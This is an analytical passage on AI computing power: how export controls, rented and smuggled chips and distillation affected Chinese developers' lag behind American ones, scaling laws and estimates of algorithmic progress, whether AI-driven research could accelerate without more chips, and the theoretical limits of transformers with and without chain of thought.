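None of this suggests that the lag grew between 2023 and the summer of 2026, and it may have shrunk a little. Its measured size depends heavily on the date, though, because progress comes in jumps as developers release new models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points on that index against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the lag could widen to nine months, but the index had also changed its tests in the meantime.

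### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

DeepSeek reported that the main training stages of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026) notes that this is neither what DeepSeek paid nor the cost of its research as a whole. The figure leaves out the experiments that led to V3's design, and at OpenAI such experiments took more computing power than the final training runs. Many people nevertheless took it for the cost of building a frontier model.

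The number of hours is believable. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each H800 averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s, or 17% of its rated speed in FP8, which is ordinary for a mixture-of-experts model. Reflection AI needed 3.2 million hours on much faster GB300 chips to do about the same amount of computation for Beam.

DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 to work around the H800's slow links between chips. They used a mixture of experts, trained in FP8, and reduced both the traffic between chips and the memory the model needs. Swanson and Tobin of The New York Times argued in January 2025 that American restrictions had pushed Chinese researchers to do more with less (*Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?*).

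Epoch AI's data give a sense of how much less:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
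| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4, about a sixteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-5, and a 120th of what xAI used for Grok 4. Moonshot was seven months behind the frontier. If model quality depended only on training compute, and the largest runs grow fivefold a year, it would have been 1.7 years behind OpenAI and three years behind xAI.

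Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, so this comparison is uncertain. Better methods were also available to everyone, since OpenAI got a respectable score from gpt-oss-120b with about as little computing power as Moonshot used. Still, Chinese developers are much less far behind in models than in computing power, and any account of the export controls has to explain why.

Chinese companies have felt the shortage most when running their models. In July 2025, users complained that Kimi K2 was slow, and Moonshot, its developer, admitted it. A year later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of GPUs, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Mint suggests that this is partly why Chinese companies give their models away. If Moonshot can't serve all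 its customers, a company with better access to chips can run the model for them.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei aimed to make about 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, which Epoch AI judged too few for frontier training. Analysts expect about 1.6 million Huawei chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that one Nvidia Blackwell equals about three Ascend 910Cs in 16-bit arithmetic, or about five chips of the newer 950 series. At those rates, Huawei's 2026 output would equal between 310,000 and 550,000 Blackwells. Fubon forecasts that Nvidia will make 8.2 million GPUs this year, roughly 15 to 26 times that amount.

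DeepSeek trains in FP8, a number format that Huawei's 910C chip doesn't support, so the company had to convert its models to 8-bit whole numbers to run them on that chip. Huawei's 950 series supports FP8, which removes one obstacle to training on it. DeepSeek is also moving its code from Nvidia's CUDA to CANN, Huawei's equivalent.

Epoch AI guessed from job advertisements that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models. There are exceptions at smaller scale. Z.ai says it trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips, and Baidu trained its Qianfan-VL models on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun processors, as Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* records. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of the full DeepSeek V4 family on a Huawei system. Post-training refines a model after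 pretraining, which is the stage that needs the most reliable large clusters.

Whether DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Ascend chips is disputed. In February 2026, before V4's release, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on banned Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)). Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

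### Rented chips, smuggled chips and American answers

Chinese developers have had access to many more Nvidia chips than the rules were meant to allow. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what is suitable for training frontier models. It puts that third at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and in April it had put the overall rented share above a third.

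Smuggling adds an unknown amount to China's chip supply. American prosecutors have charged Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI found trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 individual shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million in total.

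Prices are better evidence of scarcity than these counts, because buyers don't pay a premium for something they can easily get. According to Tom's Hardware, a B300 rack that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in the autumn of 2026. Chinese companies also bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards that year to make up the shortfall.

Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one, is another way around the shortage. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported that the White House had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way. Moonshot says that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. If the accusation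 is right, Kimi K3 was built partly with Anthropic's computing power.

### Did the shortage slow them down?

The argument that restricted chip access has barely hurt Chinese AI developers rests on the performance of their models. Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap showed no sign of growing up to the summer of 2026, although the US government kept tightening the rules. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of front-end coding tests in July 2026. One explanation that doesn't involve smuggling is that these are good companies. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that Z.ai has worked on its line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four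 times its size.

However, the most impressive of these models relied on Nvidia hardware. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, and had to combine capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies because none had enough alone. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. K3 is therefore weak evidence that a developer can keep up without advanced chips, and suggests instead that the controls leaked.

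Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more, which could delay Kimi K4 to about the middle of 2027, according to a person with knowledge of its operations quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person said that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Moonshot has already scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

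That forecast comes from one anonymous source and describes a complete cut-off, which may not happen. For a partial cut-off, ChinaTalk estimates that each 10% of China's rented computing power that the new rule stops will delay the country's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay, the figure in its headline, would require stopping about half of that rented computing power. Whether BIS stops that much will depend on licences, the exemption for recommender systems and evasion.

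These companies face obstacles besides limited access to chips. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. Reuters' sources, quoted in The Business Times, attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation. The rule on rented chips had barely taken effect by then, so it is unlikely to explain this delay, though it could explain later ones.

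The chip shortage probably slowed Chinese developers, and renting, smuggling and distillation hid much of the effect. The size of the slowdown is unclear because most of the public evidence on smuggling and distillation comes from American officials and from companies that compete with Moonshot and Z.ai. In addition, more than 40% of the models that Hugging Face examined have no indication of what hardware their makers used.

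Even with full disclosure, the comparison has no clean baseline. Epoch AI's record of the lag starts in 2023, after the first rules, so it doesn't show how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them. Chinese and American developers also differ in money and staff. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that salaries at Chinese developers are about an eighth of American ones. Scarce chips cause some of that gap, since researchers prefer to work where they can run experiments.

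China's experience under the restrictions is also weak evidence of what a worldwide shortage would do. Chinese developers were short of chips while American developers were not, so the Chinese developers could read American papers, rent American chips and train on American models' answers. If TSMC and the memory makers stopped expanding, the leading AI companies would have no better-supplied developers to copy.

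## How much of AI progress comes from computing power

Better methods and better data let Moonshot surpass GPT-4 with a fifth of the computing power. But the companies with the best methods also spend the most on chips. Researchers who have tried to separate the effect of methods from that of computing power estimate that methods improve anywhere from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

### What a further cut in error costs

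A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

**loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ**

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

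A training run takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. At the best choice the two error terms shrink in step, and the formula simplifies to

**loss = 1.69 + K ÷ C⁰·¹⁵⁴**

where C is the computing power, K is a constant and 0.154 is α × β ÷ (α + β). With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the numbers come out like this:

| Computing power (FLOP) | Loss that can still be removed | Total loss | Cut from the row above |
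|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.221 | 1.911 | |
| 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 1.845 | 0.066 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.109 | 1.799 | 0.046 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.077 | 1.767 | 0.033 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.054 | 1.744 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30% of the remaining removable loss. A doubling removes about 10%, and halving the removable loss takes about 90 times the computing power. The computing power needed is very sensitive to the exponent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on small models, with different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. At that exponent, halving the removable loss would take about 1,700 times the computing power.

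If a frontier run costs $500 million today, a run with ten times the computing power would cost $5 billion at today's prices. If computing power per dollar keeps growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, a developer would have to wait almost six years to do the larger run for $500 million.

### Why steady progress takes exponentially more computing power

In the table, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP lowers the model's average uncertainty only slightly, from the equivalent of picking among 6.8 equally likely tokens to picking among 5.7. Much of any text is easy to predict, so the later gains probably come from the hard tokens, such as the result of a calculation or the next step of a proof, where users notice them.

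Scores on benchmarks rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, until they approach the maximum. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch AI's data that a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold:

**gain in points = 6.5 × ln(new computing power ÷ old computing power)**

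Each doubling of training compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, whether it takes a run from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP or from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁷. If the largest runs grow fivefold every year, scores rise in a straight line, by about 10.5 points a year, while the cost of those runs climbs steeply. Dettmers used the same rule to predict the end of scaling.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of slower growth in training compute. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, it would add 6 points a year. If companies froze their spending on training runs, compute growth would come only from better chips and would add 2.6 points a year. Better methods would add further points in either case, unless progress in methods also depends on computing power.

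### The bitter lesson and its critics

*The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is the best-known defence of relying on computing power. Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI programs had repeatedly helped at first and then stopped helping, while general methods that could use more computation overtook this approach. One of his examples was the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how masters understand the game. He described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

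Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper. The researchers he describes lose because they plan as if their computers will stay the same, while much more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. If chips stopped improving, his lesson would hold only as long as somebody kept paying for more of them.

Sutton doubts that the success of language models supports his view. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that these models use a great deal of computation but also depend on text that people wrote, which is a way of building in human knowledge. He argued that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal against which to judge an answer. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning, to which developers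 now devote much of their training compute, partly answers this objection because the model gets feedback on its own attempts. But it still starts from a model trained on human text, and in current products the learning stops when training ends.

Sara Hooker argues in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain. Small recent models beat much larger older ones. One of her examples is the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which in 2024 outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Techniques applied after pretraining also now bring large gains with less compute. Hooker adds that scaling laws predict loss but are much less useful for predicting which skills a model will have.

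Llama 3 8B is weaker evidence against scaling laws than its size suggests. It had 22 times fewer parameters than the older model it beat, but Meta trained it on about four times as much text, so training took roughly a fifth as much computing power. More importantly, a scaling law describes how one training recipe performs at different sizes. A new recipe can beat an old one at a smaller size without contradicting the law, and Meta also used the new recipe to train larger models.

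Comparing models released at about the same time is a better test of Hooker's claim. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the computing power. GPT-5's final run also used less than OpenAI's own GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* attributes this to commercial pressure, because OpenAI did not think it had time to scale up the newer post-training methods. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds a view closer to Hooker's. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects research ideas to lead again from 2026.

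### Estimates of progress in method

To compare methods with chips, researchers measure how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same result. A method that needs a third as much has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues from Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies this measure to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using published results on two standard sets of text. The paper adds terms to Hoffmann's formula that make each parameter and each token count for more every year, and fits about 90 variants.

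The computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (90% interval 2 to 22 months), a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, better methods would have produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while computing power increased roughly a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for 58% of the combined gain.

Ho and colleagues did not observe a 22,000-fold gain directly, and they assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho concedes that this assumption is false and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. But Ho now guesses that progress is faster, at about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

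A rough calculation with the models in Epoch AI's index shows why the estimates differ so much. It takes GPT-4, from March 2023, as the baseline and uses the rule of 6.5 points to estimate how much each later model would have gained or lost from its computing power alone. Any remaining points come from methods and data.

| Model | Points above GPT-4 | Points expected from computing power alone | Implied yearly gain from methods and data |
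|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 1.1× |
| GPT-5 | 24.2 | 7.4 | 2.9× |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.8 | −9.5 | 4.4× |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.3 | −10.5 | 5.6× |

The smallest runs show the fastest progress. Part of the reason may be distillation, because the calculation leaves out the computing power that went into the model that supplied the answers. The same omission probably inflates the highest published estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got that range by drawing a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least computing power. The estimate measures how fast followers can catch up with little computing power, so it is a poor guide to how fast the leaders' own methods improve.

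The choice of estimate decides how much credit chips get. Suppose the largest runs grow fivefold a year, of which 1.49-fold comes from better price-performance and the rest from larger budgets. On a logarithmic scale, progress then divides as follows:

| Yearly gain from methods and data | Share from methods and data | Share from spending more | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach's later measurement) | 23% | 58% | 19% |
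| 3× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 41% | 45% | 15% |
| 10× (Ho's guess, 2026) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Better chips come last in every row. The 1.6 comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with training data and model size held fixed.

### Methods that only pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that methods and computing power are not separate sources of progress, although these shares are calculated as if they were. They trained small models from scratch and removed one innovation at a time, such as a newer optimiser or a newer way of marking each token's position, to see how much extra computing power the older version needed. Most innovations reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations and the change of architecture gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the recurrent network that preceded the transformer, whereas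 multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the computing power: to reach a modest loss the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the scale of 2023 and rebuilt the history of the field's gains:

- Moving from the LSTM to the transformer gave 352-fold.
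- Following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on how to divide computing power between parameters and text gave 3.7-fold.
- Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts designs, gave 2.6-fold.

The product is about 3,360-fold, which is below Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold but closer to it than the small experiments alone would suggest. The first two changes, which both help more at larger scale, account for 88% of its logarithm. A developer who stayed at tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better hardware over ten years.

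If they are right, a shortage of chips would slow improvements in methods as well as growth in the size of runs, because developers would miss gains that appear only at scale. However, the conclusion extrapolates from LSTM runs that used under 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs about 100,000 times larger. Few people have tuned LSTMs at scale, so better tuning might have narrowed the performance gap. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were looking for them. If computing power had not grown, researchers might have looked for other kinds of methods.

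Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, which may matter more than either architecture or tuning. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model recipes with public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained every combination, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were nearly independent.

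Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, a benefit that tests on small models cannot measure. They also suspect that careful filtering of text helps small models most, since a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Most of the collections they tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, so better filtering cannot keep producing gains indefinitely.

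### Falling prices for the same answers

Better methods also reduce the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell. It takes token prices from archived price lists covering April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplies them by the number of tokens each model used on the benchmark. The estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

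A price may fall only because sellers accept a smaller profit. To remove that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, a decline of about threefold a year remained, which they attribute to better methods.

The figure matches Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post comparing the estimates, adds a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because training a model to a given loss is a different task from answering a question at a given standard. *The Price of Progress* also covers only about a year and a half. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models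 and 1.7-fold for the worst. The software engineering data included only 21 prices, too few to rule out the possibility of no improvement.

Cheaper answers have not reduced the need for chips. The cost of running a whole benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose over the same period, because newer models are larger and write much longer chains of thought before answering.

### Experiments take most of the computing power

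Researchers find better methods by testing them, which requires chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
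|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP in Epoch AI's database, assuming 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Final runs make up a higher share of spending at MiniMax, but that share depends heavily on one video model, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's family of video models, the share falls to about 12%. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

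The companies spent the rest of the money on trial runs, synthetic data and models they never released. Trials have to be large because ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, as a member of the GPT-4.5 team told interviewers, and some ideas that look useless on small models become important on large ones. A company that can see what worked elsewhere should be able to skip some of this work. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not.

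Experiments are the part of research most exposed to a chip shortage. If a company's number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year while its largest training run grows fivefold, the number of experiments it can run at, say, a hundredth of that run's size halves every year.

### Whether AI researchers could manage without more chips

AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, and some people expect them to take over nearly all of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the optimistic case. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking AI systems can do grows hundreds of times faster. Once AI can do researchers' work, research effort should rise sharply, and better methods would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers.

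Whether that works depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing power and labour count equally, research output is

**output = (½ × computing powerʳ + ½ × labourʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

With the amount of computing power fixed, extra researchers multiply output by these factors:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
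|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first and last rows both come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and use the same data. The data cover headcounts, salaries and chip rents for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if computing could replace researchers. That gives a σ of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw FLOP. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, because the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper, and σ was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero.

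Their data cannot show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, every year. Later figures from Denain and Wu (the same Wu) suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs. The size of the ratio does not affect the estimates if it stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu say that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

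Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ. They ask how much more productive researchers must become, for each point a new model gains on Epoch AI's index, before progress in methods speeds itself up with no growth in computing power:

**(growth in methods ÷ growth in research effort) × (rise in research productivity per point) × 6.5 > 1**

Cunningham and colleagues assume that methods and research effort each triple every year, so the first term is 1 and the threshold for a sustained acceleration is a productivity gain of about 15% per point. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, which comes to 9% for each of the 16 points Claude had gained since February 2025. By this estimate, AI is speeding up research, but not yet enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain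 per point is rising.

The threshold depends on the disputed rate of progress in methods. With Ho's guess of tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, it falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. With Gundlach's figure of 1.6-fold, it rises to 36%. The finding that the loop falls short of the threshold therefore doesn't deserve much weight, and neither would a finding that the loop exceeds it.

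Cunningham and colleagues list computing power first among the reasons to expect no acceleration in AI progress. If better methods help only in larger training runs, thousands of AI systems doing research could produce methods that nobody has the chips to use. Later work has not settled whether computing power would prevent an acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines data instead and concludes that a shortage would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

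There are signs that AI is helping with AI research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on about 8% of working days, contributors to OpenAI's coding agent merged code that would have taken very high effort, up from about 2% a year earlier. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. That growth also has a drawback, since these models use chips that could have run experiments.

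In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and more organisational investment. On 29 November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

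Both statements can be true if AI became much more useful in the weeks between them, or if it helped all along by an amount too small to show in the index. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the later remark. In its model, adding computing power or staff speeds up progress without making it self-reinforcing, so quick releases are weak evidence that AI progress is feeding itself. The October report is stronger evidence because it compares progress with a long-running trend, and it attributes the one departure from that trend partly to chips.

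## Which limits of current models more computing power can remove

More computing power can remove some of the weaknesses that critics have named in language models. If a model fails at long calculations because writing out every step takes too much computing power, a developer with ten times as much can let it write ten times as many steps. Other weaknesses come from what the training data leave out or from what the training rewarded, and more chips alone would not remove them. Sceptics and optimists mostly disagree about which weaknesses belong in which group, and the results of 2026 have settled some of those disputes.

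### Problems that take many steps in a row

A transformer has the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers. To write one token, it passes information through them once, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier layers. The model can do billions of independent calculations in parallel, but the longest chain of dependent calculations stays the same length however long the input gets.

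Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this intuition into a proof in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They used threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. They proved that a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can reproduce any transformer's single pass if the numbers inside the transformer gain only a few bits as the text gets longer. This assumption is generous to real models, whose number formats do not grow at all. Theorists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰, and enough processors could solve them in constant time, whatever the length of the input. Many planning problems and the problem of solving systems of linear equations are almost certainly outside TC⁰, though this depends on conjectures that most theorists believe but nobody had proved by 2022.

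Tracking a series of swaps is a simple example. A ball starts under the first of five cups, and someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, 3 and 5, 1 and 4, and finally 3 and 4. The ball moves to cup 2, then to 5, then to 3, stays there during the fourth swap, and ends under cup 4. Without the second swap, it would end under cup 2. The effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the ball, so a model cannot get the answer by counting swaps. With five or more cups, following a list of any length is as hard as simulating any machine with a fixed number of internal states, and is conjectured to lie outside TC⁰.

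The proof matters less in practice than it seems to, because the cup problem has a shortcut. A model could combine each pair of swaps into one rearrangement of the five cups, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten such rounds, and a million take twenty. If each round took two layers, Llama's 80 layers would be enough for about a trillion swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their limits apply only to large enough inputs. But models have done much worse than the proof's limits would allow. Later work they cite found that GPT-4's reasoning deteriorated as the chain of dependent steps grew, which suggests that training had not taught it the shortcuts. Some problems also have no known shortcut. If the task is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeat this a thousand times, nobody knows a general way to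 skip ahead without first factoring the fixed number.

Chain of thought changes the problem. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap (2, 5, 3, 3, 4), each new token depends only on the last position and the next swap, which one pass handles easily. The written text is the model's memory between passes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much each amount of writing adds:

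| Steps written for an input of n tokens | If n is 1,000 | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | Hardly more; they know of no concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | 1,000 | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
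| Any fixed power of n | | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results are about what some transformer could do with the right parameters. They do not show that training will find those parameters, and the constructions use an idealised form of attention. Experiments are consistent with them, however. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that writing out the steps helped shallow transformers with problems of this kind. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the theory behind that result, which is that a model that does not write out the steps needs more layers in proportion to the number of steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, reports that essentially every known result puts transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰, while a transformer that can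 write without limit can carry out any computation a computer can.

A faster chip does not raise the single-pass limit, because Llama 3 70B still has 80 layers however quickly they run. It does make the written steps faster. Writing 1,000 positions with this model in FP8 takes at least 21 seconds on an H100, whose memory can deliver the parameters about 47 times a second, and at least three seconds on Rubin. Extra chips would let the developer serve more users or try several chains at once, but they would do little to speed up one chain, because each token can be generated only after the one before it.

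Developers can also get more sequential computation without more text. In a looped transformer, the model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) presents proofs that a looped model can do any deterministic calculation that a chain of thought with the same number of rounds can do, and in some cases more. Each loop still requires a full pass through the layers.

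### The cost of long texts

Each token in a transformer draws on all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs to compare in every layer. For a standard transformer like Llama 3 70B, each pair costs about 4 FLOP per layer for every number the model uses to represent a token. Adding the ordinary cost of running the parameters gives

**FLOP to read a text ≈ 2 × parameters × n + 2 × layers × width × n²**

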